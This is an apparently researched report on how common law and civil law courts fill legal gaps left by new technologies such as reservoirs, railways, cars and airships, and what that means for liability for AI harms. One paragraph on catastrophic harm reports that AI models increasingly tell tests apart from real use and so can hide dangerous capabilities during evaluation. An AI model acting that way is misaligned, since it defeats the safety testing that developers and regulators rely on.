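# How courts fill legal gaps about new technology, and what this means for accountability when advanced AI causes harm

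## What legal gaps and judicial defaults are

A legal gap is a question that a court must answer but that neither statutes nor precedents (earlier judgments) settle. New technology regularly opens such gaps because lawmakers write rules for the machines and habits they know. A gap becomes urgent when someone has suffered harm, no rule clearly covers what happened, and the person harmed disagrees with whoever built or used the machine about who should bear the loss. A parliament can put off a hard question for years, but a judge has to decide the case before the court. Legal theorists call this duty the non-liquet rule (from the Latin for "it is not clear"), and *Judicial Discretion as a Result of Systemic Indeterminacy* describes it as an obligation to decide every case, including those that no legal rule governs. The French and Swiss civil codes contain versions of this duty.

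When the ordinary legal sources don't settle a question, a judge still needs some reason to decide one way or the other. A judicial default is a court's general leaning in such cases. A court with a pro-innovation default avoids burdening the new technology, usually by leaving the loss with the victim. A court with a precautionary default tries to prevent or control a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. A court that practises regulatory deference adopts what a regulator has decided, or treats the regulator's approval as enough.

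AI now raises this problem. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that relied on an AI application, lost millions in sales and now wants its money back. The loss could fall on the retailer, the application's supplier or the developer of the underlying model. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body of senior judges, lawyers and industry experts set up under a government-backed programme, published a Legal Statement on such questions in July 2026.

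### Who pays for an injury

Tort law is the branch of private law that lets an injured person, the claimant, recover money from someone else, the defendant, whether or not they have a contract with each other. Most claims are for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this failure caused the harm. A defendant who took reasonable care is not liable in negligence, however bad the injury.

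Strict liability removes that defence. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite pays for the neighbour's cracked walls even if its crew took every precaution. Product liability, which covers harm from defective products and applies to their makers and sellers, falls between strict liability and negligence. Courts apply it strictly when an item leaves the factory different from its design. When the claimant argues that the design itself is defective, many American courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have adopted a safer one, which is much like a negligence test.

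These borders have moved before, partly because of technology. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) recounts how US courts, facing many industrial accidents, began to require proof of carelessness, where proof of causation had once been enough. Historians dispute why the judges made this change. In the 1960s, courts reversed direction and widened manufacturers' liability in response to mass manufacturing.

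To establish causation, the claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The court must also accept that the link is close enough to justify liability, since every accident has countless remote causes. Foreseeability affects both the standard of care and the closeness of the link. Nobody has to guard against a danger that no reasonable person could have anticipated, and a careless defendant is usually not liable for a kind of harm that nobody could have expected. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact chain of events. This matters for AI because a developer may fail to predict a particular output and still have good reason to expect outputs of that sort.

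A successful claimant receives compensatory damages, which are meant to put them where they would have been without the wrong, as far as money can. Courts can add punitive damages to punish and deter malicious or reckless conduct. American courts award these more readily than English ones, and courts in civil law systems have traditionally not awarded them.

The retailer in Clyde & Co's example faces nearly all of these problems. Its contracts may already divide the loss. Outside contract, negligence law in England and the United States gives limited protection against purely financial loss, and product liability mainly covers injury and damaged property. Even if the retailer overcomes these obstacles, it still has to work out whether the application or the model failed, and whether the developer could have foreseen the use.

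### Where the law runs out

Crootof and Ard think that most existing law can apply to most new technologies most of the time, and that anyone who hits a neighbour with a new gadget will face an ordinary tort claim. Their textbook, *Technology Law* (2025), gives the example of the latest Honda Civic, whose owner must obey the same speed limits as the owner of last year's model.

Gaps arise because general words have plain cases and doubtful ones. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart observed that when there are reasons both for and against applying a word, whoever must decide has to make "something in the nature of a choice between open alternatives". Dajović, in *Hartʼs judicial discretion revisited*, reads Hart as saying that the judge may then have to use reasons from outside the law. Hart's student Joseph Raz listed vagueness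 and unresolved conflict between rules as sources of gaps. He also claimed, more contentiously, that judges have discretion whenever the law appeals to moral considerations, a view examined in *Raz on Gaps*. Arguably "reasonable care" is such an appeal, and on that view almost every negligence case would contain a gap. This report uses "gap" more narrowly, so a jury that decides whether a driver was careless is not filling one, because it is applying a settled standard to facts, however much judgement that takes.

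Crootof and Ard distinguish three kinds of uncertainty about new technology, using the example of a driverless car on a motorway. Application uncertainty concerns whether and how existing law applies, such as whether a speed limit written for human drivers binds the car. Normative uncertainty concerns whether applying the law still achieves its aim. If the limit exists because people react slowly at high speed, it may serve no purpose here, but if it exists to reduce pollution, it still makes sense. Institutional uncertainty concerns who should decide. Courts can extend the speed limit to the car but lack general law-making power. Legislatures have that power but lack the expertise of agencies, and even the US road safety agency has more expertise in roads than in robots.

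Application uncertainties are either gaps, where it is unclear whether any law governs, or overlaps, where several conflicting laws plausibly do. The same invention can look like either. Crootof and Ard use an example from the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who asks students to imagine one body of law for houses, another for boats, and then the first houseboat. One can say that both bodies of law apply or that neither fits. Calling the problem an overlap strengthens the argument for clarifying existing law, while calling it a gap strengthens the argument for making new law, so each side in a dispute has a motive to choose the label that helps its case. A judge faces the same problem either way, and "legal gap" here covers both.

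A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, pointed out that the article's framework depends on empirical claims about how lawyers reason, and that Crootof and Ard leave the comparison of institutions to a later paper. That omission is a problem for anyone studying courts, since many judgments about new technology depend on who should decide.

### What a judicial default is, and what it is not

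*On Law's Tiebreakers* (Samaha, 2010) defines a tiebreaker as a decision rule that ranks below all the others and applies only when they leave a tie, like a penalty shootout in football. A judicial default has the same place in a court's reasoning, but it is less clearly separated from the earlier steps. Judges seldom announce that the law has produced a tie, and a leaning strong enough to break one may already have influenced how they read the statutes and precedents.

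A judicial default is easy to confuse with a burden of proof, which deals with doubt about facts. If the retailer cannot prove that the model caused its losses, it loses the case, even where the law is clear. A judicial default deals with doubt about the law, so it can decide a case in which the parties agree on every fact.

A canon of interpretation is a recognised guide to reading a legal text, such as the canon that a list of specific applications excludes whatever it omits. Canons apply only where there is a text, and much of tort law is made by judges and has none. Even where there is a text, canons may not settle the question. *Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge 2008) notes that critics have long complained that every canon has a counter-canon, and that law professors tell students that judges pick whichever one leads to the result they favour. When a judge chooses between two canons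 because of a general view about industry or safety, that view is the default, and the judge applies it through the canon.

In contract law, a default rule "tells a court how to fill a gap in a contract" (Boardman, 2013, *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*). If a contract does not specify when the buyer must pay, payment is due on delivery, because most buyers and sellers would want that. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner added the penalty default, which fills the gap in a way that at least one party dislikes, so that the party has a reason to speak up beforehand. They read the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854) this way. A carrier who delivers a mill's broken shaft late does not owe the mill's lost profits unless the miller warned him of what was at stake, which gives millers a reason to warn carriers. Scholars still argue about which rules, if any, are penalty defaults. Penalty defaults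 depend on parties being able to bargain before the harm, which a pedestrian and the maker of the car that hits her cannot do.

Elhauge applies the idea to unclear statutes. He argues that when text, legislative history and canons do not settle the meaning, judges should still act as the legislature's agents and adopt whichever rule leaves the least expected political dissatisfaction. The prevailing American view, which he disputes, is that judges then have no choice but to use their own judgement about what would be best. He imagines a statute with three readings, where the chance of matching what the legislature would enact is 40% for a right-wing reading, 35% for a left-wing one and 25% for a moderate one. On his approach, the court should choose the moderate reading, although it is the least likely. If the moderate reading is one step from each extreme, the right-wing reading misses what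 the legislature would enact by 0.95 steps on average (0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1), the left-wing reading by 1.05, and the moderate reading by 0.75.

When nobody can estimate the legislature's wishes well, Elhauge recommends a preference-eliciting default, in which the court rules against the side better able to get the law changed in order to provoke the legislature into making its wishes clear. This works only if one ruling is significantly more likely than the other to draw a response. He cites *Hamdan*, in which the US Supreme Court read statutes in favour of the Guantanamo detainees. The detainees had no political influence, and Congress predictably overrode the decision, which revealed its wishes. Elhauge (2002), in *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules*, rejects blanket defaults, such as reading every unclear statute to minimise change, because they take a side in disputes that the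 political process should resolve. By that standard, uniform pro-innovation and precautionary defaults are both suspect.

A theory of what judges ought to do does not reveal when a default has in fact decided a case. For that, three conditions have to hold together:

1. The ordinary sources (statutes, precedents and close analogies) did not settle the question.
2. The court relied on a general reason, such as the needs of industry, the demands of safety, or the proper role of courts, legislatures and regulators.
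3. Another default would have changed the result.

The houseboat shows how the test works. Suppose the law of houses makes an owner pay for any damage when a house collapses, while the law of boats makes an owner pay only for carelessness. A houseboat sinks and destroys a neighbour's jetty, although its owner took reasonable care. No statute or precedent mentions houseboats. A judge who wants floating homes to flourish applies the law of boats, and the neighbour bears the loss. A judge who worries about the next sinking applies the law of houses, and the owner pays. A third judge defers to the harbour authority, which inspected the vessel last month. All three conditions hold, so a default decides the case. If the owner had been careless, both bodies of law would have made the owner pay, and a paragraph in the judgment about the promise of floating homes would not have affected the outcome.

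The first condition is the hardest to apply, since the losing side can nearly always argue that the law was clear. Because of the second, the test will miss leanings that judges do not write down. For example, a judge may use analogical extension (applying a rule made for one thing to a similar thing that the rule does not mention) and write only that a houseboat floats and is therefore a boat, without explaining why floating mattered more than sleeping aboard.

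### Leaving it to the legislature

Courts facing a new technology often decline to extend liability and invite the legislature to act. In an injury case, a court that dismisses the claim for this reason is still deciding who bears the loss, because the claimant has already suffered it and the dismissal leaves it with them. A later statute will seldom help that claimant, because legislatures rarely create liability for past conduct.

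Raz argued that the dismissal is not a choice. If no law grants the right a party claims, he held, the party does not have that right and must lose. On his view, the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, so the absence of a rule never leaves a gap. Navarro (2024) rejects this argument in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*. Raz moves from "the law does not require the maker to pay" to "the law settles that the maker need not pay", but the first statement means only that no rule exists. If "permitted" means only "not prohibited", calling the maker's conduct permitted gives the maker no added protection and the judge no instruction. A duty to reject such claims would have to come from a legal source. Criminal law commonly has one in the principle that there is no crime without a law, and Article 19 of Argentina's constitution is a general rule of this kind. Private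 law usually has none, and Navarro quotes the Dutch theorist Arend Soeteman, who holds that a civil judge has no reason to refuse compensation merely because nobody forbade the conduct in advance.

Navarro seems right about this, so deferring to the legislature needs a justification, as any other default does. The effect of deferring also depends on existing law. If strict liability plainly covers an activity and a manufacturer asks the court for a new exemption, deferring means the manufacturer pays.

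There are serious arguments for waiting to make rules. A court hears two parties and cannot commission studies. Early rules can also be wasted effort. Crootof and Ard recall that in the late 1960s and 1970s international lawyers proposed whole legal regimes for weather modification, which never arrived in the form they expected. Caution can also harm people, such as patients who die while a useful cancer drug is still in testing.

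The opposing argument is about who can get a mistake corrected. Crootof and Ard point out that waiting puts the burden of seeking new law on the people the technology harms. They are often numerous and scattered, and each is only a little worse off, while the firms that profit are few and organised. Doctors recognised the dangers of leaded petrol in the 1920s, but industry lobbyists held off regulation for more than 50 years. If a court instead errs on the side of caution, the firms that object are well able to lobby the legislature. Elhauge's condition for a preference-eliciting default, a marked difference in the chance of a legislative response, would often support the same choice, although he wrote about unclear statutes and most injury claims rest on judge-made law. But an organised industry may obtain an override because it is organised, and this would count as a success on Elhauge's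 measure, which includes whatever the legislature would actually enact.

### Harm too large for damages

Catastrophic AI harm is harm caused by AI on a scale that ordinary damages could not cover. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) discusses several ways such harm could occur, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control over a system. Some of its findings bear on foreseeability. Several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, so those companies will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger. However, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer may test in good faith and still miss a dangerous capability.

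On liability, the risk managers' association Airmic reads the same report as a warning that existing frameworks may not deal adequately with AI harms. The passages it quotes give two reasons. Investigators may struggle to link an injury to any particular decision about a model's design, and many parties share the responsibility, from the firm that trained the model to the person who used it. Airmic doubts that uncertainty alone will excuse a firm that fails to take ordinary care, and it contrasts the report with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's more optimistic view that existing frameworks can address most AI harms. Both views can be correct, because frameworks that address most AI harms could still fail in a catastrophe for a reason unrelated to doctrine. A court might easily identify the responsible firm and still leave most of the victims unpaid.

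## How common law and civil law courts fill a gap

The judge in the houseboat case has two old bodies of law to draw on for a new object, and how the judge reaches an answer depends partly on the legal system. In the common law, which England developed and the United States and most former British colonies inherited, judges themselves created much of the law on injuries, and a higher court's decision binds the courts below it. In civil law systems, which cover most of continental Europe and Latin America, the judge starts from a code enacted by the legislature, and a single earlier decision traditionally binds only the parties to that case.

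The history of reservoirs, cars and airships only partly supports a common assumption among lawyers, that common law courts adapt more easily to new technology because they are not bound by a civil code.

### From stray cattle to a reservoir

When no existing rule covers a case, a common law judge looks for the closest precedents, works out what they share with it, and states a rule that covers the precedents and the new case. The same precedents will usually support either a narrow rule or a very wide one, so the judge's wording matters a great deal to later litigants.

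English judges took these steps in a dispute over a flooded coal mine. In 1860 two mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir near Thomas Fletcher's mine. The builders found five old vertical shafts filled with soil like that around them. According to the casebook notes on H2O, a platform for open law textbooks, they did not suspect these were mine shafts. When the reservoir filled that December, one shaft gave way, and water ran through disused workings into Fletcher's mine.

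Fletcher had a weak negligence claim against the mill owners. The builders had been careless, but the owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no defect, and English law did not ordinarily hold a client liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. No precedent dealt with a burst reservoir. The mill owners won in the Court of Exchequer's *Rylands and Another v Fletcher* (1865). In 1866 the next court up, the Exchequer Chamber, unanimously reversed that decision in a judgment by Mr Justice Blackburn, and in 1868 Lord Cairns quoted Blackburn's rule with approval in the House of Lords' *Rylands v Fletcher*.

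Blackburn built the rule from earlier kinds of dispute between neighbours, in which one man's cattle got out and ate another's corn, filth from a privy seeped into the cellar next door, or fumes from an alkali works made a house unhealthy to live in. In each case the victim had done nothing wrong, and the neighbour had brought onto his land something that was not naturally there, knowing that it would do mischief if it got out. The same was true of water in a reservoir. Blackburn concluded that anyone who collects such a thing on his land for his own purposes "must keep it in at his peril". If it escapes, he is liable for the natural consequences, however careful he was, unless he can show that the victim was at fault or, perhaps, that an act of God caused the escape.

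The two Law Lords who gave reasons agreed with Blackburn but differed on how far liability should extend. Cairns distinguished the natural use of land from a "non-natural use", and supported this with two earlier mining cases. In one, water had percolated downhill into the lower mine, and the lower owner had no claim. In the other, the upper owner had pumped extra water that ended up in the lower mine, and he was liable although he had worked his mine without negligence. Lord Cranworth went much further, and thought the general question was whether the defendant's acts had caused the damage, regardless of how careful he had been. If later courts had followed Cranworth, little would have remained of negligence in English law. They adopted Cairns's phrase instead, and have argued ever since about which uses of land are non-natural.

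None of these judges admitted to filling a gap, and Cairns called the principles "extremely simple". But English judges had reached opposite results from the same precedents, so the precedents had not settled the question. Blackburn's general reason was that no mischief would have happened without the mill owners' act, so it was just that they should answer for it. This reason matches none of the three defaults, although a pro-innovation default would usually have produced the opposite result.

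The rule survives in a narrower form. In *Cambridge Water*, decided in the 1990s, solvent from a tannery had seeped through the floor into the groundwater and contaminated a company's water supply. The *Cambridge Water Company* judgment records that people at the time would have expected spilled solvent to evaporate, and that the only foreseeable harm was someone being overcome by fumes. Storing the chemicals was a non-natural use (Oxford University Press, *Chapter 12 Interactive key cases*), but the tannery escaped liability because nobody could have foreseen that type of damage. Defendants under *Rylands* can therefore avoid liability if the type of harm was unforeseeable, but still not by showing that they took reasonable care. The House of Lords (2003) reviewed the rule again after a failed water pipe had damaged the ground around a gas main, and kept it within narrow limits. Some lawyers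 now think the rule matters little, because negligence, nuisance and statutes cover most of the same cases. Several American courts had refused to adopt it in the first place.

### What happens to inventions in tort law

*Rylands* was an unusually tidy case. Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, looked at how American tort law first dealt with cars, aeroplanes, radio and television, and Tasers, and described five recurring themes:

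1. The first cases to reach court may be unlike the later ones, yet the rules that come out of them last surprisingly long.
2. Courts may rely on analogies that rest on similarity of form, and these do not wear well.
3. Courts can find it hard to separate an invention's unreasonable risks from the benefits that people see in it.
4. Early adopters may have claims that are harder to identify, and harder to win, than the claims of the mainstream users who come later.
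5. While victims and their lawyers are unsure that a claim exists, few of them sue, and this can go on for a long time.

A court decides only the dispute in front of it, and if that dispute is unusual, the rule may suit only unusual disputes. *Nason v West* (1900), described in a later Californian judgment quoted by the legal research company Alexi, concerned a carefully driven motor carriage that had frightened a horse. The New York court accepted that a machine that went "puffing and snorting through the streets" might be a nuisance, but held that this one was not. The ruling was sensible for frightened horses but a poor starting point for the law on high-speed collisions, which became the main danger of cars once the horses had gone.

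Blackburn avoided the trap in Graham's second theme by comparing a reservoir's water with a cow according to the harm each causes if it gets out and who put it there, rather than how they look. Still, the earlier cases shaped his rule, which requires land and an escape from that land. It therefore fits a leaking tank better than a dangerous product that its maker has deliberately sold.

A common law judge can fill a gap only if someone sues. Fletcher, who ran a coal mine, had a large, visible loss with an obvious source, and he still waited more than seven years for a final answer. A victim with a small loss and an uncertain claim may well give up, which leaves the gap open for the next victim.

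### Judges who must decide but may not legislate

Two articles of the French Civil Code of 1804 are in tension. Under article 4, a judge can be prosecuted for refusing to decide a case on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient. Article 5 forbids judges to lay down general rules when deciding cases. An early twentieth-century paper, *Judicial Powers of Interpretation Under Foreign Codes*, traces article 5 to the Parlements, regional high courts that issued regulatory decrees for future cases until the Revolution ended the practice.

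The drafters of the French Civil Code knew it had gaps. One of them, Portalis, left it to experience to fill the gaps one after another, as quoted in Ricou (2015), *Le silence au service de la production juridictionnelle du droit*. French judges fill them by reasoning from analogy and the general spirit of the law, with help from earlier decisions and scholarly writing. But in the classical system a single ruling binds no other court, even if it comes from the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court. If the Court of Cassation finds an error of law, it sends the case to a different lower court, which may disagree with its view. The next lower court has to follow the Court of Cassation's view of the law only after a second appeal, heard by the full bench, and only in that case. It therefore tends to take a long run of decisions to establish a firm rule in France. Ricou adds that French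 judges are sometimes uneasy about making law and often do it discreetly.

Switzerland lets judges fill gaps more openly. Under article 1(2) of its Civil Code, in force since 1912, a judge who finds no provision and no customary law must decide "according to the rule he would establish as a legislator". Eugen Huber, who drafted the code, thought that a code never contains the whole of the law, and that pretending it does confuses the code with the law. The judge may not follow personal sympathy. The rule has to suit future cases as well as the present one, fit the rest of the code, and draw on approved scholarship and earlier decisions. The chapter *Switzerland* (2017) distinguishes an original gap, which the legislature overlooked, from a subsequent gap, where the need for a rule arose later. If the legislature left a rule out on purpose, there is no gap. New technology mostly produces subsequent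 gaps.

Swiss judges have used this power sparingly. *Some Observations on the Role of the Judge* (von Overbeck, 1977) describes a handful of examples and reports the Swiss scholar Arthur Meier-Hayoz's view that judges find lawmaking a burden. They prefer to present a new rule as an interpretation of an old one and to leave their policy reasons unstated. The Federal Court has also warned several times against finding gaps too easily. Nobody seems to have counted the cases, so the claim that judges rarely use this power rests on the impressions of scholars who know the case law well.

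In one of von Overbeck's examples, from the 1960s, building machinery took up part of a street and for two years made it hard for customers to reach a nearby tea-room and bakery. Under the code, an excessive nuisance had to stop, while a tolerable one could continue without compensation. This one was plainly excessive, but stopping it would have meant abandoning the building. The Federal Court held that modern mechanical building methods had revealed a gap in the code. It filled the gap as a legislator would, by letting the builder continue but requiring payment. Meier-Hayoz doubted that this was a true gap, since the code did contain an answer, though a bad one. The court's solution separates whether an activity may continue from who pays for the damage, two questions that arguments about new technology often treat as one.

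The German Civil Code, in force since 1900, has no rule for how judges should decide matters it leaves unregulated. The first draft required judges to decide them by analogy with the code's own provisions, but a second commission removed that article. According to *Judicial Powers of Interpretation Under Foreign Codes*, the commission's members doubted whether applying old principles to something that had not existed when the code came into force was analogy. Twelve years after the code took effect, a German court had to decide such a case.

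### An airship, a power line and a lorry

German law had dealt with railways early. Prussia enacted its Railway Act in 1838, when the country had one line, 34 kilometres long, between Berlin and Potsdam. Under the key section, translated in *Risk and Strict Liability* (Brüggemeier, 2012), the company had to pay for damage to people and goods unless the victim was at fault or an unavoidable external event had caused it. The riskiness of railways did not count as such an event. The jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny, whom the state consulted, seems to have had in mind a Roman rule that made ship's carriers and innkeepers liable for their guests' goods without fault. In 1871 the new German Empire adopted a similar rule for deaths and injuries on all its railways. In 1909, two years after the first official count found only 10,000 cars in the country, it made car operators strictly liable too,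 but it still had no statute for aircraft.

In January 1912 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's high court, decided the case of a Zeppelin that had made a forced landing. An exceptional storm tore the airship loose, and its anchor chain injured a man who had come to watch. According to the summary in the University of Texas' *Tort Law* collection of German cases, liability depended on fault alone, although the railway rule was an obvious candidate to extend by analogy. The operator owed particular care, but it had not been negligent in preparing or making the flight, anchoring the ship or cordoning it off. The spectator therefore bore the loss, and any stricter rule had to come from the legislature.

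The Air Traffic Act of 1922 made operators strictly liable for accidents, ten years after the judgment. The Reichstag had been debating an air-traffic bill with strict liability before the Empire fell in 1918. The Zeppelin case is a less clear example of a court leaving a gap for others to fill than comparative lawyers suggest when they cite it as the model. The railway statute excused companies for acts of God, and the Reichsgericht classed the storm as one. The spectator might therefore have lost under the railway rule as well, unless the court had treated an airship's weakness in high winds as one of its inherent dangers. On the test set out earlier, it is doubtful that the default decided the case. The 1922 Act had no such excuse, so it went further than applying the railway rule by analogy would have.

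The German position became a principle in *BGHZ 55, 229* (1971), where the Bundesgerichtshof, the postwar high court, held that strict liability exists only where the legislature has expressly ordered it, and that judges may not generalise from those statutes. Victims of each new technology must therefore wait for a statute that covers it before they can claim under strict liability. Zech points out in *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* that patent law assigns the benefits of a new technology to its inventor, but no general rule assigns the risks. Even minor changes can take a long time. A bill of the late 1970s, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Drucksache 8/108*, proposed extending strict liability to all lines carrying electricity, gases, vapours and liquids, and ending the exemption for motor vehicles built to go no faster than 20 km/h. That exemption was still in force more than thirty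 years later, despite general annoyance with it.

Austria had almost the same statutes, for railways from 1869 and for cars from 1908, but its courts read them differently. Spitzer (2013), in *Betrieb und Betriebsgefahr im EKHG*, explains that the Austrian Supreme Court treats them as examples of a wider idea, that danger can be a ground for liability just as fault can, and so extends strict liability by analogy to dangerous enterprises. The test, taken from the scholar Armin Ehrenzweig, covers businesses that harness enormous natural forces, move heavy masses at great speed, make or use explosives, undermine the ground or make the air unsafe. The court has applied it to a high-voltage line with hanging wires (1947), a factory whose fumes rotted textiles within a very short time (1958), and a firework company. It refused to apply it to a motorboat and to a ride-on mower that can fling stones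 at up to 200 km/h, one of which smashed a person's facial bones. Spitzer finds these refusals hard to defend. The Austrian legislature has since covered particular hazards such as nuclear plants and genetic engineering, but a general clause was still a draft in 2013, after a first attempt met fierce opposition.

French judges went furthest, with the least statutory text to rely on. Article 1384(1) of the Civil Code made a person liable for damage caused by "things in one's keeping". The drafters of 1804 had meant the phrase only as an introduction to the articles on animals and collapsing buildings. In *Teffaine* (1896), the Court of Cassation used it to hold the owner of a steam tug liable after the boiler exploded because of a hidden defect and killed a mechanic, although nobody had proved fault. In 1898 Parliament, which had been debating workplace accidents since the 1880s, passed a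 compensation law that took most of them out of the ordinary courts.

The law on road accidents took longer to settle. In 1925 a lorry overturned and badly injured a girl, Lise Jand'heur. Under the slow procedure that follows from article 5, the Court of Cassation reversed one appeal court, a second appeal court refused to follow it, and the full bench settled the matter in 1930. The keeper of a thing that causes damage is liable unless he proves an external cause, such as an event that he could neither foresee nor resist. Proving that he took care is not enough. French lawmakers enacted a special regime for road accidents only in 1985, under pressure. Three years earlier, in *Desmares*, the Court of Cassation had ruled that a victim's own carelessness would no longer reduce the damages unless the keeper could neither foresee nor resist it. Many French lawyers read this as a deliberate provocation.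 It looks very like the preference-eliciting default that Elhauge recommends, though the court did not rely on his theory.

| Gap | What the court did | What the legislature did next | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, airships | Required fault (1912) | Strict liability for aircraft (1922) | 10 years |
| Austria, dangerous enterprises | Strict liability by analogy (from 1947) | Statutes for single hazards; no general clause by 2013 | More than 65 years |
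| France, workplace machines | Strict liability for things (1896) | Workplace accident law (1898) | 2 years |
| France, motor vehicles | The same rule, confirmed by the full bench (1930) | Road accident law (1985) | 55 years |
| Switzerland, building machinery | Allowed the work, with payment (1960s) | The same solution, written into the code (2012) | Over 45 years |

The intervals do not measure how fast legislatures answer courts, because the German air bill and the French workplace law were both already being prepared for other reasons. They do cast some doubt on the idea that an organised industry will quickly get an unwelcome judgment overturned. French lorry owners and Austrian factories lived with strict liability for decades. Insurance is a likely reason, as Brüggemeier suggests, because a firm that can insure against a loss and pass on the premium has less cause to fight the rule.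 That explanation works for lorries, but it would not apply to a harm too large to insure.

### Which courts are more flexible

The common law is faster. The judges in Fletcher's case established a binding national rule between 1866 and 1868, while French courts took 34 years to get from *Teffaine* to the full-bench ruling in *Jand'heur*. But a rule that binds quickly also lasts, and English courts took more than a century to settle that *Rylands* covers only foreseeable kinds of damage. The Argentine commentator Machado, quoted in *Judicial Powers of Interpretation Under Foreign Codes*, thought that to seek uniform decisions "is to paralyze the evolution of law", and that judges should follow earlier rulings only once those rulings have stood the test of time.

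The results fit the assumption even less well. No common law court did for cars what the Court of Cassation did in 1930. Brüggemeier describes American law as a negligence system with marginal corrections, and motorists in England are still liable mainly for carelessness, although courts in both countries could have drawn on *Rylands*. Judges everywhere failed to solve the worst problem of the industrial age, workplace accidents. Legislatures had to step in, first in Germany in 1884, then in England in 1897, France in 1898 and the American states between 1910 and 1920.

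Civil law judges are also freer than their official theory suggests. In 1861, before Bavaria had a strict liability statute for railways, a Munich court held a railway company liable for damage from a locomotive's sparks. It reasoned that the company's licence allowed it to run trains but that running them was in itself culpable. When arsenic in factory fumes killed hundreds of bee colonies in Saxony and the beekeepers could not prove carelessness, the Reichsgericht found fault because the managers should have known that the plant was dangerous. Austrian courts refuse strict liability for the machines that groom ski slopes, yet Spitzer notes that the injured skier wins every time. Merely driving one during opening hours can be careless if the trip was not strictly necessary. German judges also extended the 1922 Act to damage by low-flying aircraft, including in a 1938 case about silver foxes.

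These judges filled gaps while claiming to apply the law of fault. Victims received compensation, but the judges did not state the rule they were really applying, so operators could not find out how much care was enough. Blackburn's openness was valuable for that reason, and because a legislature can correct a rule more easily when the court has stated it.

Legal family therefore predicts less than one might expect about how courts fill gaps. Germany and Austria both had codes and nearly the same railway and car statutes, yet their courts gave opposite answers on whether to extend those statutes. German judges treated the list of strict liability statutes as complete and applied fault liability to anything not on it, while Austrian judges treated the list as a set of examples. The statutes did not dictate either reading. The courts differed in their view of who should add to the list, which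 is a judicial default in the sense used here.

### Old law for new machines

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) favours slow, case-by-case development over legislation, and argues that the general law of tort, contract, property and crime can already handle AI and whatever comes after it. Dickinson sees a repeating cycle, from the printing press and the lift to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. In this account, the resulting statutes are often bad because legislators cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing knowledge that a good technical rule needs. Organised firms also shape the statutes, so rules aimed at companies like Google and Facebook end up protecting them. Outdated rules then stay in place because agencies face so many procedural hurdles. Dickinson does not rule out legislation, but thinks legal change should be "rare, modest,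 and general".

German history supports part of this, because the flaws in Prussia's early Act took a long time to fix. Savigny's Roman model came from contract law, so railway companies could make passengers and workers sign away their rights, and they regularly did. Legislators closed that loophole for transport contracts in 1861 and for employees only in 1869. The section on property damage remained in force until 1940. But the Act is also some evidence against the claim that early legislation suppresses new technology. Prussia made its railways strictly liable when it had only one line, and Brüggemeier notes that the network still grew rapidly.

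Dickinson fears that premature statutes will lock in early designs, but by Graham's account judges lock things in too. An early judgment about a frightened horse is also a premature rule, and the court adopts it without legislative hearings. Judges face the knowledge problem as much as legislators do, and they learn about a technology only from whichever victims happen to sue. If few do, the law does not develop. Dickinson could reply that a later court can distinguish or overrule a bad precedent more easily than a legislature can repeal a bad statute. The history of *Rylands* shows that courts do make such repairs, but that they can take a long time.

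Even if judges made no mistakes, advising a court to apply existing law would not tell it whether to use negligence or strict liability, because existing law contains both. The Court of Exchequer and the Exchequer Chamber both believed that they were applying existing law to Fletcher's mine. The choice between the two rules decided who paid, and older principles supported either one. Courts face the same choice with AI, on a larger scale. If the first AI cases to reach judgment concern defamatory chatbot answers or a retailer's lost sales, courts will choose between fault and strict liability with those losses in mind. On Graham's account, a later court facing a catastrophe could end up working with the rule they chose.

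## Judges and the railways: the claim that courts subsidised industry

In *The Transformation of American Law, 1780–1860* (1977), the legal historian Morton Horwitz made the well-known argument that nineteenth-century American judges chose fault over strict liability to help the railways. Historians call this the subsidy thesis, because a firm that does not have to pay for the injuries it causes receives something like a public grant, except that the injured pay for it. If Horwitz is right, a pro-innovation default shaped American accident law for decades.

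### What Horwitz claimed

Horwitz starts from the claim that the older law was strict. He writes that American law around 1800 contained "a general private law presumption in favor of compensation" (quoted in Gifford, 2018, *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*). Lawyers expressed this presumption in a Latin maxim that people must use their property so as not to harm others. Horwitz thinks that when judges of that time spoke of negligence, they usually meant that someone had failed to do a specific thing that a contract or statute required.

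Judges then replaced this presumption with a general requirement to prove carelessness. The change began with collisions on roads and at sea, where both parties had contributed to the crash, and from about 1840 it spread to other injuries. Horwitz also claims that the new requirement favoured growing industries, because railways and factories caused many injuries that nobody could trace to a careless act.

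His most contentious claim is that judges intended this result. State legislatures had helped canal builders in the 1820s and 1830s with monopolies, franchises and borrowed money. Cash grants to railways would have needed new taxes and provoked an open fight about who gained from them, whereas a change in legal doctrine "can more easily disguise underlying political choices". Lawrence Friedman gives a similar account in his history of American law, but he thinks there was no conspiracy and that judges, like farmers and merchants, shared a widespread wish to see railways built.

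Judges rarely wrote that they wanted to help industry, but a Tennessee court came close in 1853. It wanted perfect safety for passengers, but also rules reasonable enough that people would still put time and capital into railways. Despite this concern for investment, it made the railway pay a passenger injured by the company's carelessness.

### A driver, a householder and a neighbour

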